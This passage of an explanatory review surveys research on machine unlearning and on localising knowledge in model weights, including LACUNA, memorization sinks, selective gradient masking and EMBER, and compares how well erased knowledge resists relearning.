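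They then continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. For a passage about someone in the third group, for example, they computed the gradients but set them to zero everywhere except in that group's weights. Ordinary text updated the whole model. Three of the groups then supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the knowledge to be removed had entered the model through 15% of the eligible weights.

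The locations are scattered individual weights, so no method that zeroes whole neurons could match them exactly. In a preliminary test, the researchers also tried reserving complete neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised about equally well. The size of the reserved share mattered more. With only 1% or 2% of the weights reserved, neither model memorised a usable amount. This lower limit applies to weights chosen at random, and fewer might be enough if training could determine which weights to use.

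To measure precision, they scored each weight by how much an unlearning method had changed it, or by how far the method had reversed what the model learned about the people. If learning changed a weight by Δ_inj and unlearning changed it by Δ_unl, one of the scores is

$$s=-\,\Delta_{\text{inj}}\,\Delta_{\text{unl}}$$

A weight that rose by 0.05 during learning and fell by 0.04 during unlearning scores 0.002. If it had risen by another 0.04 instead, it would score −0.002. Precision is then the probability that a random weight from the forget set's location scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere:

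$$\text{precision}=P(s_{\text{inside}}>s_{\text{outside}})$$

A perfect method would reach 1, and a method that ignored the location would get 0.5. The researchers calculated this with several scores and reported each method's highest result, which is generous to the methods.

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward weights in a few layers, MemFlex uses gradients to decide which modules to retrain, and SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability. They added a fourth, OracleGrad, which is gradient difference restricted to the correct weights. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. Its last two columns give the percentage of tokens the model still predicted correctly.

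| Method | Precision | Details to forget | Details to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

SimNPO removed most of the targeted details while barely favouring the weights that held them. Each method's precision was almost the same in the larger model, at 0.512 for SimNPO and 0.911 for OracleGrad. OracleGrad's precision was high because it was allowed to edit only the weights that held the details. Its better results on the other measures are more interesting. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the score on the MMLU exam by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

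The researchers then checked whether the details came back. They trained each unlearned model further on questions about other invented people, asked it about the 100 people it should have forgotten, and counted those whose details appeared at least once in 200 attempts. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the email addresses of a large share of them, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise methods erase knowledge that imprecise ones only hide.

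Their other results weaken that conclusion. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the test as well as OracleGrad did, although its precision was still close to chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, with a precision of 0.500. The experiment also lacks an important control, in which OracleGrad's training procedure is applied to 15% of the wrong weights. Without it, the experiment can't show whether OracleGrad's advantage comes from editing the right weights or from editing only a limited number of them.

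LACUNA also can't show where ordinary training stores a fact. The same models memorised considerably more when all their weights could change, so the restriction produced an arrangement that ordinary training would not have. Knowing the location would not make it safe to zero either. The reserved weights already served other purposes before the models were trained on the invented people, and training on ordinary text continued to change them. Setting these weights to zero, 15% of those eligible, would therefore remove far more than the email addresses.

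### When the wrong weights work as well

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the control that LACUNA lacks. They tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, and used 10% of the pairs as the forget set.

The researchers first tested three existing methods of choosing where to edit. Each method selected 10% of the value vectors, and the researchers updated only those vectors when training the model to forget. One method scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of its value vector. All three methods balanced forgetting and retention worse than a random 10% did. In the Llama model the differences were mostly small, with 0.529 for random vectors and 0.525 for the best of the three, but in the OLMo model random vectors led by 0.582 to 0.542.

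Perhaps the methods had simply looked in the wrong place. To find out, Lee and colleagues controlled the location themselves:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, using all its weights.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They made the model forget by retraining either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Their main measure builds on extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word. A model that needs the first quarter of an answer before it can supply the rest has an extraction strength of 0.75. The researchers blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and measured the area under the curve, where larger is better.

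| Unlearning method | Llama: true location | Llama: other location | OLMo: true location | OLMo: other location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

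Knowing the true location made no clear difference. None of the 16 comparisons, across two measures, came close to statistical significance. Each average covers five runs, so a small advantage could have gone undetected, but the results don't show the large benefit one would expect if forgetting had to happen where the knowledge was.

The feed-forward formula shows how this can work. Suppose learning a fact changed the value vector of neuron 1 by d. When the neuron's activation is 2, the layer's output changes by 2d. If neuron 2 has an activation of 1 on the same input, subtracting 2d from its value vector cancels the change exactly, although neuron 1 still holds everything it learned. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they trained each layer's feed-forward output to match that of a model that had never seen the forget set. Editing the other location produced about as close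 a match as editing the true one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of parameters. This holds for the model's outputs, but knowledge cancelled by an edit elsewhere may return more easily than knowledge removed where it is stored. In the example, a different input could activate neuron 1 without neuron 2. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) provides some evidence for this concern. It locates vectors in two models that seem to encode particular concepts, and finds that common unlearning methods hardly change these vectors and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. An obvious next experiment is to repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison and then measure how fast each version of the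 model relearns the knowledge.

The result applies less directly to zeroing than to retraining, because zeroing can't give neuron 2 an opposing vector. It applies fully to MIP-Editor, whose forgetting came almost entirely from retraining the neurons on its path.

### Training a model so that part of it can be zeroed

Ordinary training can leave knowledge in places that are hard to find or to separate. An alternative is to decide during training where the knowledge will go. Maini, Mozer and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers (*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, 2023). They gave random wrong labels to 10% of the training images. A network can only learn that a particular photograph of a frog is a "truck" by memorising it, so accuracy on these labels measures memorisation.

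In normally trained networks, researchers removed the most influential units one at a time until the prediction for an image changed. In most layers, a unit was a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The removed units came from many layers. Five is very few, but the count covers only the units necessary for the prediction, not every unit that contributes to it. A prediction that contradicts the network's general knowledge should also be easy to change.

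The researchers' training method, example-tied dropout, keeps some units active for every image and assigns each image a small additional set that is active only when the network trains on that image. After training, they zeroed all the additional units.

| Dataset | Mislabelled images, before → after | Correctly labelled images, before → after | New images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
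| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Each dataset has ten classes, so guessing would reproduce about 10% of the wrong labels. The networks reproduced far fewer, presumably because they now classified the pictures by what they really showed. A network trained with ordinary dropout still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels. Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy on correctly labelled training images by up to nine points. Most of the images the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorised them as well.

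A wrong label conflicts with everything else the network has learned, whereas a memorised story is mostly ordinary language. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) show that this difference affects how well memorised text can be removed. They trained a language model on 20,000 short children's stories, plus another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Zeroing neurons chosen by integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively, with little other damage. It was less effective on the natural stories and harmed the model more. Tests that use random strings may therefore make memorised text look easier to isolate than it is.

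Ghosal and colleagues next tried a strict separation, in which the repeated stories updated only one set of neurons (the memory neurons) and all other text updated only the rest (the general neurons). The model learned more slowly, and zeroing the memory neurons harmed its performance on new stories, more so as training went on. This happened because the memory neurons stayed active on all text, even text that could not update them, so the general neurons learned to depend on their output. The researchers call this co-adaptation. For example, if the correct output is 1 and the memory neurons happen to contribute 0.4, the general neurons will learn to contribute 0.6, and zeroing the memory neurons then leaves 0.6 instead of 1.

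The solution resembles example-tied dropout. In each layer, 70% of the neurons are general neurons, which are active for all text. The other 30% are "sinks", and each story activates its own fixed selection of about a third of them. The model has far fewer sinks than stories, so many stories share each sink. All stories, including the repeated ones, can update the general neurons, so those neurons could memorise too. The argument is that memorised details fade there because training on other stories keeps overwriting them. A story's sinks are switched off for most other stories, so the details survive and accumulate in the sinks. The general neurons also learn to work with a changing selection of sinks, so they come to depend less on any one of them.

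With the sinks zeroed, the model did about as well on new stories as one trained normally. Normal training had brought the loss on repeated stories close to zero. Zeroing the sinks raised it to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on general web text, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. So a good deal of the memorisation remained outside the sinks. The method also requires labels showing which passages are copies of each other. It still worked when 10% of these labels were wrong, but not when 50% were. Ghosal and colleagues leave to future work whether an attacker could still extract the text.

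*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does report a relearning test, and the test covers a whole subject. Its method, selective gradient masking, is close to the training that Wybitul and colleagues used to separate biology from other topics. Both groups trained models of the same size on Wikipedia and reserved the same number of neurons and attention heads for biology in each block.

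Biology articles again update only the reserved weights, and the model reads a tenth of the other articles with those weights set to zero. This practice, which the strict separation lacked, stops the model from coming to rely on the reserved neurons. The remaining articles update all the weights, because some of them, such as articles about medicine, may contain some biology. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, biology in unlabelled text mostly updates them too. The researchers measured this in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. The share that leaked fell as they increased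 the model's size from 8 to 64 million parameters.

To test relearning, they trained each Wikipedia model further on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had learned biology normally.

| How the model lost biology, or avoided learning it | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Representation misdirection after normal training | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
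| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking, then zeroing the reserved weights | 350 |

The model with zeroed weights took as long to relearn biology as one trained without any biology articles. This is the strongest evidence so far that zeroing can erase knowledge and not just block it. The method needs about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance. Part of the slow relearning may also be due to the model being slightly weaker, since in a fairer comparison the later part of its relearning looked like that of the model whose training data left out only biology articles. The models are tiny, so the researchers had to judge knowledge by loss instead of by answers to questions.

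The comparison does not include zeroing selected neurons in a normally trained model, the method most relevant to knowledge neurons and selective pruning. That test would zero the 64 neurons per block that a ranking linked most strongly to biology, then measure how fast the knowledge returned. Representation misdirection retrains a model's weights, so we cannot infer from its 50 steps how quickly knowledge would return after zeroing.

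### Why removed knowledge returns

Sometimes the rest of a network compensates for a missing part without any training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers reduce the probability of whichever token is most likely at that point. The two findings suggest why a deletion test can underestimate how much the deleted part contributed. For example, if an early layer adds 4 to the right answer's score and a late layer subtracts half of that, the net gain is 2. Removing the early layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4.

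McGrath and colleagues saw such backups even in models trained without dropout, which would otherwise be a natural explanation for them. They tested whole layers, and single neurons may not have such backups, although the critical units that Qin and colleagues found could clearly substitute for one another.

Further training can rebuild much more. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small models to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked units by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, zeroed the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. Their numbering suggests that the units were coordinates of the token vectors between blocks rather than feed-forward neurons.

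Pruning reduced the name-recognition score of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, from 0.937 to 0.034, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After two passes through the training data, the score had recovered to 0.915. The units most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last layers before pruning, but more of them were in the middle layers after retraining. Units that took over the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. One had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words, and later also responded to "Damascus", "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a unit's old and new roles is loose.

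A neuron that already responds to "Egyptian" needs only a small change to respond to "Maltese", which would explain why relearning is fast. Superposition would also then be an obstacle to permanent removal, because the network could relearn a removed concept by adjusting any of the many neurons that serve several related concepts.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. The retraining used thousands of labelled examples of the same skill that the pruning had removed, so the models may have learned it afresh. Lo and colleagues had no model that had never known place names to compare them with. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues' relearning test is informative because it includes that comparison. The choice of units is also doubtful in DistilGPT2, another of the three models. Zeroing the half most responsive to place names lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while zeroing a random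 half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. After eight more passes through the data, the model with the targeted half removed scored 0.507, above its original 0.434, so it had evidently not finished learning the task before the pruning.

Knowledge may also return because part of it was never in the layers that researchers edited. Before the first block, a transformer looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector per token. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, point out that most methods for erasing a concept leave this table alone, so the vector for "Hogwarts" still carries its association with Harry Potter. Their method, EMBER, breaks the token vectors down into features that small groups of tokens share, and subtracts the ones that belong to the concept:

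$$e_t \leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Here e_t is the vector of token t, F is the set of features linked to the concept, z_i is the direction of feature i, Y_{i,t} is how strongly token t has feature i, and δ sets the strength of the edit. With δ = 1, the formula removes the concept's entire estimated contribution and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

The researchers erased 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to the Second World War, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. Then they trained the models briefly on a few paragraphs about the concept and tested them again. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 84% of the questions correctly before erasure. CRISP retrains a model to suppress a concept's autoencoder features. The method in the last row uses features of feed-forward activations found by a similar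 factorisation.

| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | 23% | 70% |
| The same with EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| The same with EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| Feed-forward features with EMBER | 29% | 35% |

Representation misdirection reduced the model to guessing, but a few paragraphs restored most of what it had known. The paragraphs can hardly have contained all the answers, so much of the knowledge must have survived the erasure. Editing the embeddings as well made the knowledge considerably harder to recover. None of these methods zeroes neurons, but a method that zeroes them only in feed-forward layers would leave the embedding table unchanged.

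Editing only the embeddings lowered accuracy from 84% to 46%, although it affected at most 174 tokens per concept. Random noise of the same size on the same tokens lowered it only to 77%, so the direction of the edit mattered. The model also uses embeddings to identify what a question is about, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much knowledge of a concept they store. When asked for the main character in Harry Potter, an edited Gemma model responded with a request for context, though it could still generate text about Prince Harry. As with disabling the neurons that identify one particular person, editing the embeddings may only block access to facts stored elsewhere. A model that can no longer interpret a name would also learn less from new paragraphs that use it, which could account for some of the resistance to relearning.

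The edits covered only tokens drawn from English text. Suslik and colleagues expect the concepts to remain accessible in other languages, which would mean the facts were still in the model.
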